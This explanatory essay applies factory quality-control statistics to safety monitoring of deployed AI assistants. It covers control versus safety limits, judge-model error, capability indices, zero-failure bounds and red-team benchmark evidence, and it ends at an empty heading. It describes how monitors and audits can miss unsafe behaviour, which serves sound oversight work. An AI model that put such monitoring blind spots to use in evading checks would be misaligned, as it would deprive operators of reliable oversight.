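# Behavioural baselines and safety limits in the monitoring of deployed AI

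## Control limits, specification limits and what is measured in deployed AI

Monitoring a deployed AI system, such as a public chat assistant, involves checking separately whether its behaviour has changed and whether it is acceptable. An assistant may behave just as it did last month and still do too much harm, or it may change noticeably while staying well within what its operator and the law allow.

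For a century, manufacturers have had to judge whether a process has changed and whether its output is good enough, and quality engineers use a different kind of limit for each question. They compute control limits from the process's own past measurements, and a new measurement outside those limits suggests that the process has changed. A customer, designer or regulator sets specification limits by deciding what output is good enough, whatever the process usually produces. JMP's *Control Limits in Control Chart Builder* (2026), a page from the manual of a statistics program, describes control limits as "calculated from data" and specification limits as "defined by the customer or design". A safety limit is a specification limit whose purpose is to prevent harm. It can apply to a single output (no answer may contain working instructions for a nerve agent) or to a rate (no more than one conversation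 in a thousand may break a serious rule).

### Shewhart at Bell Laboratories

Specification limits are older than control limits. Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, traced them to the gauges of nineteenth-century workshops in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939). In his account, the first makers of interchangeable parts, around 1787, aimed for exact dimensions, which were neither achievable nor necessary. By about 1840, manufacturers were checking shafts and bearings with a "go" gauge, which the part had to fit. By about 1870, they had added a "no-go" gauge, which the part must not fit. Together the gauges set an upper and a lower limit, and any part within those limits passed.

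Some fraction of the parts always fell outside the limits, and reducing that fraction cost money. Some tests also destroy the part, such as measuring how long a fuse takes to blow. Engineers therefore had to use samples to predict what a process would produce next. In 1924, Shewhart proposed a way to do this in a memorandum of about a page. He developed it in papers such as *Quality Control Charts* (1926) and then in a book.

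In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) started from the idea that no process repeats itself exactly. He asked readers to write the letter *a* over and over. No two letters come out alike, for reasons the writer could never list in full, but one person's letters stay within a range that distinguishes them from another person's. Mohammed (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, an introduction for healthcare workers, repeats the exercise with seven ordinary letters and an eighth that looks plainly wrong because Mohammed wrote it with the left hand.

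The seven letters differ through common-cause variation, the routine variation of a process that has not changed. The eighth differs because of a special cause, a specific reason that somebody can find, which here is the use of the left hand. (Shewhart called the two types "chance" and "assignable" causes, and defined an assignable cause as one that an experiment can find without costing more than the discovery is worth.) The two types need different remedies. Mohammed warns against sorting the seven letters into better and worse and trying to learn from the best, since the same conditions produced all of them. Anyone who wants better letters has to change the process, for instance by typing them. For the eighth letter, the remedy is to investigate what was different about how it was written.

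Engineers call a process that shows only common-cause variation "in control", or stable. Shewhart considered a phenomenon controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future. A process can be in control and still produce bad output, as when a lathe consistently cuts shafts two millimetres too wide.

In the 1939 lectures, Shewhart drew both kinds of limit on a single line, with the tolerance limits of the 1870 gauges on the outside and two "action limits" between them. Inspectors use the tolerance limits to judge finished pieces, and engineers use the action limits to decide when to examine the process so that future pieces will vary less. A piece that lands outside the action limits but inside the tolerance limits passes inspection, but it also gives engineers a reason to check the machine. The drawing assumes that the process varies little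 enough for its action limits to fit inside the tolerance limits, which calculating the limits doesn't guarantee. Engineers measure the fit with a ratio called a capability index.

### How to build a control chart

Two telephone products in Shewhart's 1931 book, labelled Type A and Type B, show how the method is used to decide whether a high defect rate warrants investigation. Each month, inspectors recorded how many pieces they had examined and how many were defective. In May, 15 of 498 Type A pieces were defective, and in February, 3 of 99 Type B pieces were. Both rates are 3.0%, compared with yearly averages of about 1%.

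Before drawing a chart, someone has to choose what to measure and make sure the measurements are sound. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, treat this as a separate phase that comes before any analysis and that later phases depend on. This phase includes a sampling plan. A good plan groups the data so that a special cause makes one sample differ from the next, instead of widening the spread within each one. If a company updates its assistant on Wednesdays, a sample that runs from Monday to Sunday mixes two versions, which makes the change harder to see.

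The next step is to set the behavioural baseline, which is the level and spread of the measurement over a reference period when nothing special was going on. Mohammed suggests 20 to 25 points as a typical minimum. The standards body ASTM, in its practice for control charts, asks for at least 30 when each point is a single observation, and ideally 100 or more numeric values. Shewhart had twelve months. The points have to stay in the order in which they arose, because pooling them preserves the average but hides when something went wrong. MacTutor, an online archive of mathematical biography, describes keeping this order as Shewhart's important departure from the statistics of the time, which pooled measurements without regard to sequence.

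The centre line is the average over the reference period. For Type A that is 63 defective pieces out of 5,797, or 1.09%. The standard error measures how far one month's figure typically strays from the average by chance. For a proportion it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average and n is the number of pieces in the sample. Critical Manufacturing's *Fraction Defective (p)*, a help page for factory software, gives this formula and sets the limits at p plus and minus three standard errors, cut off at zero and one. Inspectors examined an average of 483 Type A pieces a month, so the standard error is 0.47 percentage points and the upper limit is 2.5%. Type B's upper limit is higher, at 3.3%, because its samples were smaller, about 149 pieces a month. The limit for February is higher than 3.3% because inspectors examined only 99 Type B pieces that month.

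May and October (2.8%) fall outside the limits for Type A, but no month does for Type B. A defect rate of 3.0% was therefore a reason to investigate Type A but not Type B. The calculation does not include a tolerable defect rate, so it does not show whether 3.0% was acceptable to the telephone company.

Including disturbed months in the baseline makes the limits too wide. If engineers find and remove the causes of the disturbances in May and October, they should drop those months and recompute the limits. The Type A average then falls to 0.72% and the upper limit to about 1.9%. Each new sample is then compared with these fixed limits, and a point outside them triggers an investigation. Zwetsloot and colleagues want an action plan in place before the first alarm. They also add a maintenance phase, in which someone periodically checks that the baseline still fits and rebuilds it if it does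 not.

Control limits are usually set at three standard errors because Shewhart found that this seemed to work. Narrower limits lead people to look for problems that don't exist, and wider ones let real problems go unnoticed. Shewhart wanted to minimise the combined loss from these two errors, but admitted that nobody could compute the best limit exactly. Theory gives some support for using three. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite spread, at most one point in nine from a stable process will fall beyond three standard errors. If the points follow a normal distribution, about three in a thousand will, and the average run length, the mean number of samples until an alarm, is about 370. In SAS's *PCHART Statement*, the documentation of another statistics package, the multiple is left to the user, who can also replace the computed centre line with a known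 rate. If an engineer enters a desired rate that differs from the actual one, the limits no longer describe the process.

Shewhart's justification was practical. At Bell he followed about thirty telephone items, made in lots of millions a year. In 1923–24 they showed control 68% of the time and averaged 1.4% defective. By late 1926, after engineers had looked for the causes of the points outside the limits, those figures were 84% and 0.8%. There was no comparison group, and Shewhart conceded that the evidence is one-sided. It suggests that points outside the limits have causes worth finding, but doesn't show whether points inside them do too. A second case provides some evidence about the points inside. Engineers testing a cheaper insulating material took 204 resistance readings and averaged them in fours. Several averages fell outside the limits, and the engineers found and removed several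 causes. A new series then stayed entirely within the limits, and considerable further work found no more causes.

### Limits for single items and charts of averages

Many control charts plot averages, and a common mistake is to draw specification limits on them. This is a mistake because an average varies less than the individual items that go into it. The University of Queensland course page *Samples instead of individual values* gives the control limits for single values as the mean plus and minus 3s, where s is the standard deviation, and for means of n values as the mean plus and minus 3s/√n. The limits are therefore five times closer together with samples of 25, and twenty times closer with samples of 400.

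Suppose that an assistant's answers receive quality scores from 0 to 100, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the operator requires every answer to score at least 60. The monitoring team plots the average of 400 answers each day. The standard error of that average is 0.5, so the control limits are 78.5 and 81.5. If someone also draws a line at 60, every point will sit far above it. Yet if the scores are normally distributed, about 2.3% of answers fall below 60, or about nine in each day's sample. The textbook *Statistics for Six Sigma Made Easy* gives the same warning about factory parts. Tolerances apply to individual parts, so drawing them on a chart of averages can make a bad process look as if it is running well. Quality America's *Use of Specification Limits on an X-bar Chart* (2010) explains that this happens because the plotted points are not individual measurements.

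The opposite error is to judge single answers against the control limit of 78.5, which would mean rejecting 44% of the output of a system that had not changed.

A safety limit on a rate can meaningfully be drawn on a chart that plots rates, because the units match. But the control limit and the safety limit still have different sources and call for different actions.

### What operators can chart in a deployed AI system

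A factory can measure diameters directly, but monitoring a chat assistant first requires turning text into numbers. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes a general method in which each completed interaction receives a score for some property, such as reliability or safety, and the monitoring works on the sequence of scores. Some scores require only counting. For example, an operator can chart the share of outputs that a filter flags, the share of requests that the assistant refuses, or the share of calls to outside tools (a search engine, a calendar, a payment system) that return an error. Other scores require judgement, and for these many operators use a judge model, a second language model that reads the conversation and grades it against a written rule. Xie also lists hallucination rates (how often the system makes false claims), corrections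 by users, and error rates for particular groups of people.

Special causes also come from more sources than in most factories. The model may change, and so may the instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation, the documents from which the system retrieves facts, or the policy on what to refuse. Users' behaviour may also change, for example when a school term begins or a new trick for getting round the safeguards spreads online. Xie proposes that statisticians move the deployment question from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?" The second question accurately describes what a change detector tests, but it should not replace the first. A detector compares new behaviour with a reference period, so it will not raise an alarm if a system was unsafe throughout that period and remains unsafe in the same way.

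The formula for a proportion assumes that conversations are independent and that each has the same chance of a violation. A user who tries the same trick thirty times makes those conversations dependent on each other, although a random sample from heavy traffic will seldom include many of them. The chance of a violation also changes as the mix of users and topics shifts from week to week, even when nothing special has happened. Zwetsloot and colleagues caution that extra variation of this kind, or correlation between successive points, produces many misleading signals unless the analyst modifies the standard method. One remedy they discuss is to compute the limits from the observed scatter of the weekly rates instead of from the formula. This works well only if common causes and sampling error account for all of that scatter.

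The judge's mistakes affect every figure on the chart. Let r be the true rate of violations, s the share of violations that the judge catches, and f the share of conversations without violations that it wrongly flags. The chart then shows a rate of rs + (1 − r)f. For example, if the true rate is 0.30% and the judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.13% of the other conversations, the chart shows 0.40%.

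If the judge's error rates stay constant, they have little effect on detecting change, because the baseline contains the same errors. But they seriously distort the assessment of whether the assistant's behaviour is acceptable. A flawless assistant would fail a safety limit of 0.10%, because the judge's false flags alone come to 0.13%. A change in the judge can also look like a change in the assistant. If an update raised the judge's false flags from 0.13% to 0.38%, the chart would rise from 0.40% to 0.65% even though the assistant's behaviour had not changed. Operators can guard against this by having the judge grade the same set of human-labelled conversations every week, since any change in those grades comes from the judge.

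### A weekly audit of 10,000 conversations

For example, an assistant's operator might audit a random sample of 10,000 conversations each week. Over the reference period, an average of 0.40% of them, or 40 a week, contained a serious policy violation. This example assumes that the auditors' verdicts are correct. The standard error is √(0.004 × 0.996/10,000), or 0.063 percentage points. Control limits set three standard errors either side of the average are 0.21% and 0.59%, so any weekly count from 22 to 58 is routine.

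Suppose the safety limit is 0.10%, or ten conversations in each sample, and the weekly counts are 37, 44, 35 and 41. The counts are stable and within the control limits, but they are about four times the safety limit. The lower control limit is twice the permitted rate, so a week that met the safety limit would count as unusual. If the assistant handles five million conversations a week, the observed rate amounts to about 20,000 serious violations a week.

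Suppose the safety limit is 1.0% and one week the auditors find 65 violations, a rate of 0.65%. That is four standard errors above the average, far more than sampling variation would readily produce. The week is unusual, but it is acceptable because the rate is well under the limit.

How unusual the week at 0.65% is depends on the baseline. If the underlying rate varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points because the mix of users changes, this variation adds to the sampling error, and the control limits widen to 0.16% and 0.64%. The week is then only just outside them. The safety limit stays the same because it was not derived from the scatter of the data.

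Crossing the two questions gives four combinations, each with its own response.

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Rate stays near 0.40%, safety limit 1.0%: leave alone | Rate stays near 0.40%, safety limit 0.10%: redesign or withdraw |
| **Unstable** | One week at 0.65%, safety limit 1.0%: look for a cause | One week at 1.40%, safety limit 1.0%: contain first, then look for a cause |

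A stable and acceptable system is hard to leave alone because routine variation can look like deterioration. Violation rates of 0.31% one week and 0.52% the next are both routine, but a manager who asks for an explanation of the rise will usually get one. If the team rewrites the assistant's instructions after each high week, it adds a new source of variation. Bell's engineers had noticed by 1920 that such constant adjustment made quality worse. The team should still continue the audit, since next week may be different, and respond to individual violations. A user who received a dangerous answer needs attention whatever the rate was that week.

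When a system is stable but unacceptable, looking for a cause specific to this week is wasted effort, because the same problems occur every week. The 40 violations are what the model ordinarily produces with its current instructions and filters. The operator has to change the model, the instructions or the filters substantially, or withdraw the system or the feature until it can. Mohammed makes the same point with the seven handwritten letters, where the stakes are lower. After a redesign, the old baseline no longer applies, and the team needs a new reference period before it can compute control limits again.

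The unusual week at 0.65% calls for an investigation but is not an emergency. The cause may be harmless, or it may push the rate past 1.0% next month, and nobody can tell which until they find it. An unusually good week also calls for investigation, because a fall to 0.15% might come from a real improvement, which the operator would want to keep, or from a broken judge. Shewhart's link between control and prediction is another reason to investigate. W. Edwards Deming, who edited the 1939 lectures, wrote in the foreword that where control is lacking any inference is "little better than conjecture". If the process is changing, a rate of 0.65% shows that last week was acceptable but gives little assurance about next week.

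When the rate jumps to 1.40%, the operator limits the damage before looking for a special cause, because the search can take days and the harm continues in the meantime. Xie lists responses that an alarm might trigger, including falling back to another system, sending cases to human reviewers and suspending a feature. The factory equivalent is stopping the line. Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that many modern processes cannot simply stop, so the team should choose its containment measures in the plan it writes in advance. Containment can also destroy evidence. An operator who rolls back the model, the instructions and the filters at once may end the harm without learning which of them caused it. Keeping the logs and a copy of the faulty configuration takes little effort and preserves evidence for the investigation.

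## Capability indices and how far they apply to AI

A capability index compares the variation a specification allows with the variation in the process, so calculating one requires both a limit set outside the process and data from the process itself. Car makers have long required minimum index values from their suppliers, and in 2026 a group of software engineers calculated an index for two AI products.

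### Cp, Cpk and their relatives

In the formulas below, LSL and USL are the lower and upper specification limits, μ is the process mean, σ is the process standard deviation, and T is a target value.

| Index | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Cp | (USL − LSL) / 6σ | The width of the specification with the width of the process, wherever the process is centred |
| Cpk | The smaller of (USL − μ) / 3σ and (μ − LSL) / 3σ | The distance from the mean to the nearer limit with half the width of the process |
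| Pp and Ppk | As Cp and Cpk, with σ estimated from all the data pooled | The same, including slow changes over the whole period |
| Cpm | (USL − LSL) / 6√(σ² + (μ − T)²) | As Cp, with a penalty for missing the target |

*What is Process Capability?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with limits of 8 and 20, a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 2. Cp is 1.0, so the process would just fit within the limits if its mean were 14, the midpoint. Because the mean is 16, Cpk is only 0.67. With a target of 14, Cpm is 0.71. Most safety limits are one-sided, because they set a maximum amount of harm but no minimum. In that case Cp and Cpm do not apply, and Cpk reduces to (USL − μ) / (3σ), where USL is the upper limit.

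The indices appeal to managers because they seem to show how often very rare failures will occur, using only a modest sample. For a centred process with a normal distribution, NIST's table gives 0.27% of output outside the limits at a Cp of 1.00, 64 items per million at 1.33 and two per billion at 2.00.

Cpk and Ppk differ only in how the engineer estimates σ. For Cpk, the usual practice is to group items made close together in time and measure the spread within the groups. For Ppk, the engineer pools everything, so differences between groups count too. (Usage varies. NIST calculates what it calls Cpk from the pooled standard deviation.)

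The choice between Cpk and Ppk can decide whether a supplier passes. *Understanding Process Capability Indices*, by Steiner, Abraham and MacKay, uses the diameters of 100 shafts, measured in 25 groups of four, with specification limits 25 microns either side of the nominal size. The shafts have a Cpk of 1.71 and a Ppk of 1.32. QS-9000, the car industry's quality standard at the time, used cut-offs of 1.33 and 1.67, so the shafts clear the higher cut-off on Cpk but miss even the lower one on Ppk. The groups differed from one another, and the average of one group lay outside the control limits. When the data were altered to remove that instability, Ppk rose to 1.48 and Cpk did not change. The paper recommends Ppk in every case, because the customer receives all of the variation, whatever its source.

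### Why an index needs a stable process

A capability index calculated from pooled data can't reliably predict failures if the process changed while the data were being collected. Suppose a judge model gives each of an assistant's answers a harm score from 0 to 100, and the operator has set an upper limit of 60. Halfway through the month, an update raises the mean score from 20 to 44, while the standard deviation stays at 8. The index is 1.67 for the first half and 0.67 for the second. The month as a whole has a mean of 32, a standard deviation of 14.4 and a Ppk of 0.65, which is lower than the index for either half and describes neither version. If the scores in each half follow a normal distribution, the new version puts 2.3% of answers over the limit and the old one puts almost none. Next month's failures therefore depend on whether the operator keeps the update, which the pooled index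 doesn't show.

For this reason NIST defines capability only for a process that is in control, and Minitab's *Assistant Normal Capability Analysis*, part of the manual for another statistics program, calls for data from a stable process. Steiner and colleagues allow one kind of exception. A cutting tool wears down steadily, so the process drifts and a control chart will show it as unstable. But if workers always replace the tool in time, every part may still be well within the specification limits. For such cases, Steiner and colleagues suggest plotting the index for each reporting period and checking whether it is steady. A rough equivalent in AI is an assistant whose stored documents go out of date between monthly refreshes.

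In the same example, an engineer who samples only the first few parts after each tool change will see a stable chart and a high Ppk, even if the tool makes bad parts at the end of every cycle.

### The shape of the distribution

On its own, the assistant's older version has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8. With a limit of 60, its Cpk is (60 − 20) / (3 × 8), or 1.67. The limit is five standard deviations above the mean, so in a normal distribution about 0.3 outputs per million would exceed it.

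Harm scores may well be lopsided, though, with most answers near the bottom and a long tail of bad ones. A shifted exponential distribution has this shape. If it starts at 12 and has a scale of 8, its mean is 20 and its standard deviation is 8, so its Cpk is also 1.67. The share of answers scoring above 60 is e^(−(60 − 12)/8), or e^(−6), which is 0.25%. An assistant that gives a million answers a day would exceed the limit about twice a week if its scores were normally distributed, and about 2,500 times a day if they followed this exponential distribution.

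Steiner and colleagues make the same point with a pair of curves, and conclude that nobody should directly compare indices from processes whose output distributions have different shapes. They want a histogram alongside every index. A histogram would reveal the problem in this case, since 1,000 exponential scores look nothing like a bell curve, but it would miss a departure from normality that begins further out. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is usually only a little over three standard deviations above the mean, so the figure of 0.3 per million beyond a limit at five comes from the assumed normal curve rather than from data near the limit.

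NIST suggests transforming the data until they look normal, or using indices built on percentiles. One such index replaces the mean with the median, and 6σ with the distance between the 0.135th and 99.865th percentiles. For the exponential scores it gives 1.61, which is high enough to cause little concern. The value is this high because the formula splits the total spread equally between the two sides of the median, when nearly all of it lies above. A second version on the same page uses only the spread on the side of the limit, from the median to the 99.5th percentile, and gives 1.15. The percentile approach therefore works only if the engineer picks the right formula and has enough data to estimate a percentile that one output in 200 exceeds.

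### Uncertainty in the estimate

Even with a stable process and a normal distribution, a calculated index is an estimate from a sample. NIST gives an approximate 95% interval:

Cpk ± 1.96 × √(1/(9n) + Cpk²/(2(n − 1)))

An estimate of 1.33 from 50 items has an interval from about 1.05 to 1.61. With a single upper limit, those ends correspond to roughly 800 and 0.7 failures per million. A manager who sees only "1.33" cannot tell that the data fit both rates. With 1,000 items the interval narrows to 1.27–1.39, or about 70 to 15 failures per million. NIST recommends at least 100 items for a capability study, as do Steiner and colleagues. The interval formula covers only sampling error, so applying it to the exponential scores would give an equally narrow interval around the wrong failure rate.

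### Objections and replies

Statisticians have argued about these indices for decades. Gunter's four-part series "The Use and Abuse of Cpk", which Steiner and colleagues recommend as a review, appeared in the magazine *Quality Progress* in 1989. Pignatiello and Ramberg titled a conference paper "Process capability indices: Just say no!" A 2002 review by Kotz and Johnson covered some 170 publications on the subject from 1992 to 2000, and the *Journal of Quality Technology* printed comments on it, including a *Discussion* by Spiring, Cheng and colleagues (2002).

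The Pyzdek Institute's *It's time to ditch process capability indices* cites Pignatiello and Ramberg and gives several reasons to abandon the indices. People calculate them for processes that are unstable or far from normally distributed. An unscrupulous supplier can choose a study period too short for special causes to show up. Each index covers only one measurement, but a product has dozens that matter. A low value doesn't indicate whether to reduce the spread, move the mean or reconsider the specification. The institute prefers to report yield, the share of output that passes.

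*On some subtle misconceptions about process capability indices* also objects that an index value does not correspond to a consistent level of defects or show whether a process is on target. NIST's limits of 8 and 20, with a target of 14, can illustrate both problems. A process with a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2 has a Cpk of 1.0, as does one with a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 1, which is well off target. If both are normally distributed, the first process puts 0.27% of its output outside the limits and the second puts half that.

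Defenders of the indices mostly accept these facts and argue for using the indices better. Porter (1990), in *Process Capability Measurement*, holds that they give managers a simple benchmark when used correctly and are preferable to many other measures of a supplier's performance. *Process capability indices (2025)*, from the journal *Quality Engineering*, calls them a very valuable summary but warns that the point estimate on its own can mislead. Others have modified the formula. One variant, Cpm, falls to 0.63 for the off-target process above and stays at 1.0 for the other. *An overview of theory and practice on process capability indices (2009)* favours another, Cpmk, which penalises both a missed target and closeness to a limit. These changes do little for harm scores, which should be as low as possible and so have no target in the middle of a range.

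Balestracci, in *Call Me Old Fashioned*, a column in *Quality Digest*, objects that a static summary contains nothing about the process that produced the data, and prefers a plot over time. Steiner and colleagues' proposal partly meets this objection, because they ask suppliers to submit a control chart and a histogram with Ppk. The Pyzdek page recommends yield instead of an index, but one reader, Oleg Janke, fairly replied that if the process is unstable, last month's yield is no better as a forecast than last month's index.

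The complaint about yield is hardest to answer where the operator can count failures directly. An engineer with 100 shafts and no defects has to extrapolate from the spread to estimate a defect rate as low as one in a million. An AI operator with millions of graded conversations can often count how many exceeded the limit, without assuming any distribution. An index is more useful when failures are too rare to count, but that is also when it relies most on the assumed shape of the tail. ASTM's *Cpk vs Ppk* acknowledges that people often skip the checks for stability and normality. It also warns against labelling Ppk "long-term" when the data cover only a short span, and that warning applies to an AI team that calculates Ppk from a week of traffic.

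### Limits on each output and limits on a rate

Much of the behaviour that operators want to prevent has no natural scale. An answer either discloses a patient's records or it doesn't. For such behaviour, a limit on each output and a limit on the failure rate are separate rules. A system can stay within a rate limit of one failure in 1,000 outputs and still break a per-output limit every day.

The Cpk formula gives a meaningless index when each violation is recorded as 1 and each acceptable answer as 0, because the upper limit could go anywhere between 0 and 1. At a violation rate of 0.4%, the standard deviation is 0.063, so the index would be 2.6 with the limit at 0.5 and 5.3 with the limit at 1.

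A more sensible method works backwards from the failure rate. It calculates how many standard deviations from the mean a limit would have to be for a normal distribution to have that share of its values beyond it, then divides by three. A failure rate of 0.4% corresponds to 2.65 standard deviations and an equivalent index of 0.88. A rate of one in a million corresponds to 4.75 standard deviations and an index of 1.58. A system with the second rate fails 4,000 times less often than one with the first, but its index is less than twice as high.

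Converting a failure rate to a capability index adds no information and makes some important differences harder to see. The index is 0.88 whether 10,000 conversations contain forty rude answers or forty working recipes for a poison. It is also the same whether the forty failures are scattered across all topics or all fall among the 100 conversations held in one minority language, where 40% of users would have received a bad answer. The formula does not include the failure rate that the operator considers tolerable, so a team that adopts the customary factory minimum of 1.33 has in effect chosen a safety limit of about 33 failures per million, even if no one has checked whether that rate is acceptable for the harm in question.

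### What a run without failures can show

If the limit is one failure in a million, most tests will find no failures. When n independent trials all pass, the rule of three puts the failure rate at no more than about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n trials pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

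Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, brought the rule to surgeons' attention when many were reporting keyhole operations with no serious complications. None of the published series they examined included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, that record was still compatible with a risk of anything from 0.4% to 12%. Drug regulators also rely on the rule, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which adds that it can overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect.

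Showing that a rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean trials. A single failure raises this to about 4.7 million. Even a system with a true rate of one in two million, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing three million clean trials. At 10,000 audited conversations a week, collecting three million trials would take 300 weeks. By then the operator would have replaced the model several times, and the early trials would come from a system no longer in use.

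If a test has too few trials, the rare event it is meant to study may never occur, and the empty result can look like a finding. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure (2026)* describes an AI experiment in which tools failed at random at set rates, the rarest being one in 1,000, one in 2,000 and one in 10,000. The 90 test conditions at those rates had at most 50 trials each, and no failures occurred in any of them. Even at one in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that 50 trials will contain no failure, so the empty results reflected the number of trials and were not evidence about the model.

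Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to safety benchmarks to work out how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible failure rates. A clean run on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, cuts the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14, but the odds of 0.1% against 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3. A benchmark of this size therefore gives good evidence about common failures and almost none about rare ones. Kaur also calculates that skilled attackers could provide much stronger evidence than fixed prompts. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt gives as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts used to test for a failure rate of one in 1,000. Those percentages are illustrative, and the result would help to show whether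 a model is safe or unsafe, not how often ordinary users will encounter a failure.

The rule of three also requires independent trials drawn from the traffic that the limit covers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how unevenly failures can be spread. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. Each model gave 3.13 million answers in total, about as many as are needed to support a one-in-a-million limit. Even if every answer had been harmless, the result would have covered only those 313 requests as worded, and innocuous rewording shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

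Angell and colleagues also reduce the number of trials needed. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the copy. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method requires access to the model's internal workings. Because it gives a probability for each request, an operator would also need to know how often users send such requests to compare the result with a limit on the overall rate.

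Some statisticians object to using the 95% bound for decisions at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a deliberately pessimistic bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation, and recommends stating what is already known as a prior distribution and using the full range of uncertainty. The result then depends heavily on the prior. After three million clean trials, two standard "uninformative" priors give expected rates of one in three million and one in six million. For a safety limit that an outside body will check, the rule of three at least prevents the operator from lowering the bound by choosing an optimistic prior.

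### A capability index for two AI products

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, apply a version of Cpk to AI. Their paper, which Albertini and colleagues posted in February 2026 for a conference on AI engineering, sets out four steps. The team agrees a specification limit with the people who will rely on the system. It draws a test sample that represents the different kinds of case in their real proportions. It then estimates a 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the test results at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time (here 1,000 times). Finally, it calculates an index. For a lower limit, this is

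(mean − LSL) / (mean − lower end of the confidence interval)

Values below 1.0 count as unacceptable and values above 2.0 as excellent.

The first product estimates free deck space on offshore oil platforms from photographs. An expert set an acceptable range for each image, and the company required the estimate to fall inside it at least 70% of the time. It did so for 35 of 42 images, or 83%. The bootstrap mean was 83.4%, with an interval from 71.4% to 92.9%, which gives an index of 1.12. The paper prints the formula for this case with the numerator and denominator swapped, but the result follows from the correct version. The second product detects credit card fraud and had to catch at least 98% of frauds. It caught 8,951 and missed 82, a rate of 99.1%, which gives an index of 1.98.

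An ordinary Cpk divides by three standard deviations of the process's output. More data makes the estimate of that spread more precise but doesn't shrink the spread. Albertini and colleagues instead divide by the half-width of a confidence interval, which for a proportion p measured on n test cases is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The half-width shrinks as n grows, so the index rises with the square root of n.

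The cargo system's rating therefore depends on how many photographs the team labels. At the same 83% accuracy, with one image in six wrong, 20 correct out of 24 would score about 0.9 and count as unacceptable, 100 out of 120 would reach 2.0, the threshold for excellent, and 3,500 out of 4,200 would score between 11 and 12. The index measures how certain the team can be that average accuracy exceeds 70%, and a value above 1 means only that the confidence interval lies entirely above that limit. Capability in the engineers' sense requires nearly all output to be inside the limits, which this index doesn't measure. Converting the failure rates in the standard way gives equivalent indices of 0.32 for the cargo system and 0.79 for the fraud model.

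The result is also less certain than an index of 1.12 suggests. A system that was right exactly 70% of the time would get 35 or more of 42 images right in about 4% of tests. An exact binomial interval, which is an equally standard choice, starts at 68.6% for the same result, below the 70% limit. Using it would reduce the index to 0.91 and change the verdict from "can be considered for deployment" to "unacceptable".

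The fraud model's interval, by contrast, is too wide. With 9,033 frauds and a detection rate of 99.1%, it should run from about 98.9% to 99.3%, which would give an index of about 5.6. The published interval of 98.55% to 99.67% is what a sample of about 1,100 frauds would produce. Albertini and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have resampled a smaller subset, but their description of the method does not confirm this. The limit also covers only missed frauds, so the index is unaffected by the 10,365 legitimate transactions that the model wrongly flagged, which made up more than half of its alerts.

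Albertini and colleagues showed the two products' results to four practitioners, two of whom had led the work on those products. Each practitioner heard a 15-minute presentation of the method and then gave their views. All four strongly agreed that the method was useful and that they would adopt it, and they strongly endorsed the bootstrapping step. A research engineer questioned what the index adds when the average is so far from the limit that the decision is obvious. Albertini and colleagues answer that a standard indicator makes decisions less subjective. A machine-learning engineer pointed out that sampling in realistic proportions is not always desirable, because rare frauds or small ethnic groups may need extra weight. Two practitioners felt that the method was built for a single metric, to which Albertini and colleagues reply that a team can calculate several indices and act on the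 lowest. None of the reported comments concerns the effect of test-set size. Albertini and colleagues acknowledge that people who have just heard researchers present their own method may be inclined to agree with it.

The cargo data could support a real capability index. The system's raw output is an area in square metres, and the expert set an upper and a lower limit for each image, so the team could measure where each estimate fell within its range and how widely those positions varied. To assess the success rate over time, the team could calculate it for each of, say, 30 weeks and use the variation between weeks as the spread. That would also test for stability, which a single batch of 42 images can't do. The errors occurred in images with shadows, fog on the camera or containers the colour of the deck, so a foggy month might bring the success rate below 70% without any change to the model.

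The first three of Albertini and colleagues' steps are still a clear improvement on reporting only the 83%, because they require the company to state the limit before deployment, choose test cases that resemble real use and show how uncertain the result is. For a limit on a rate, requiring the whole confidence interval to meet the limit is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to deploy. The rule doesn't need an index, because "35 of 42 correct, interval 71% to 93%, limit 70%" gives the same evidence and also shows the size of the test.

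## What goes wrong when one limit does both jobs, by calculation

An operator that uses one limit for both questions will make mistakes, and the weekly audit described earlier shows how large they can be. The audit samples 10,000 of the five million conversations held each week. Violations average 0.40% of the sample, and any count from 22 to 58 is within the control limits of 0.21% and 0.59%. The calculations below use different safety limits, because some mistakes arise when a system is well within its limit and others when it is far outside.

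### Average run length

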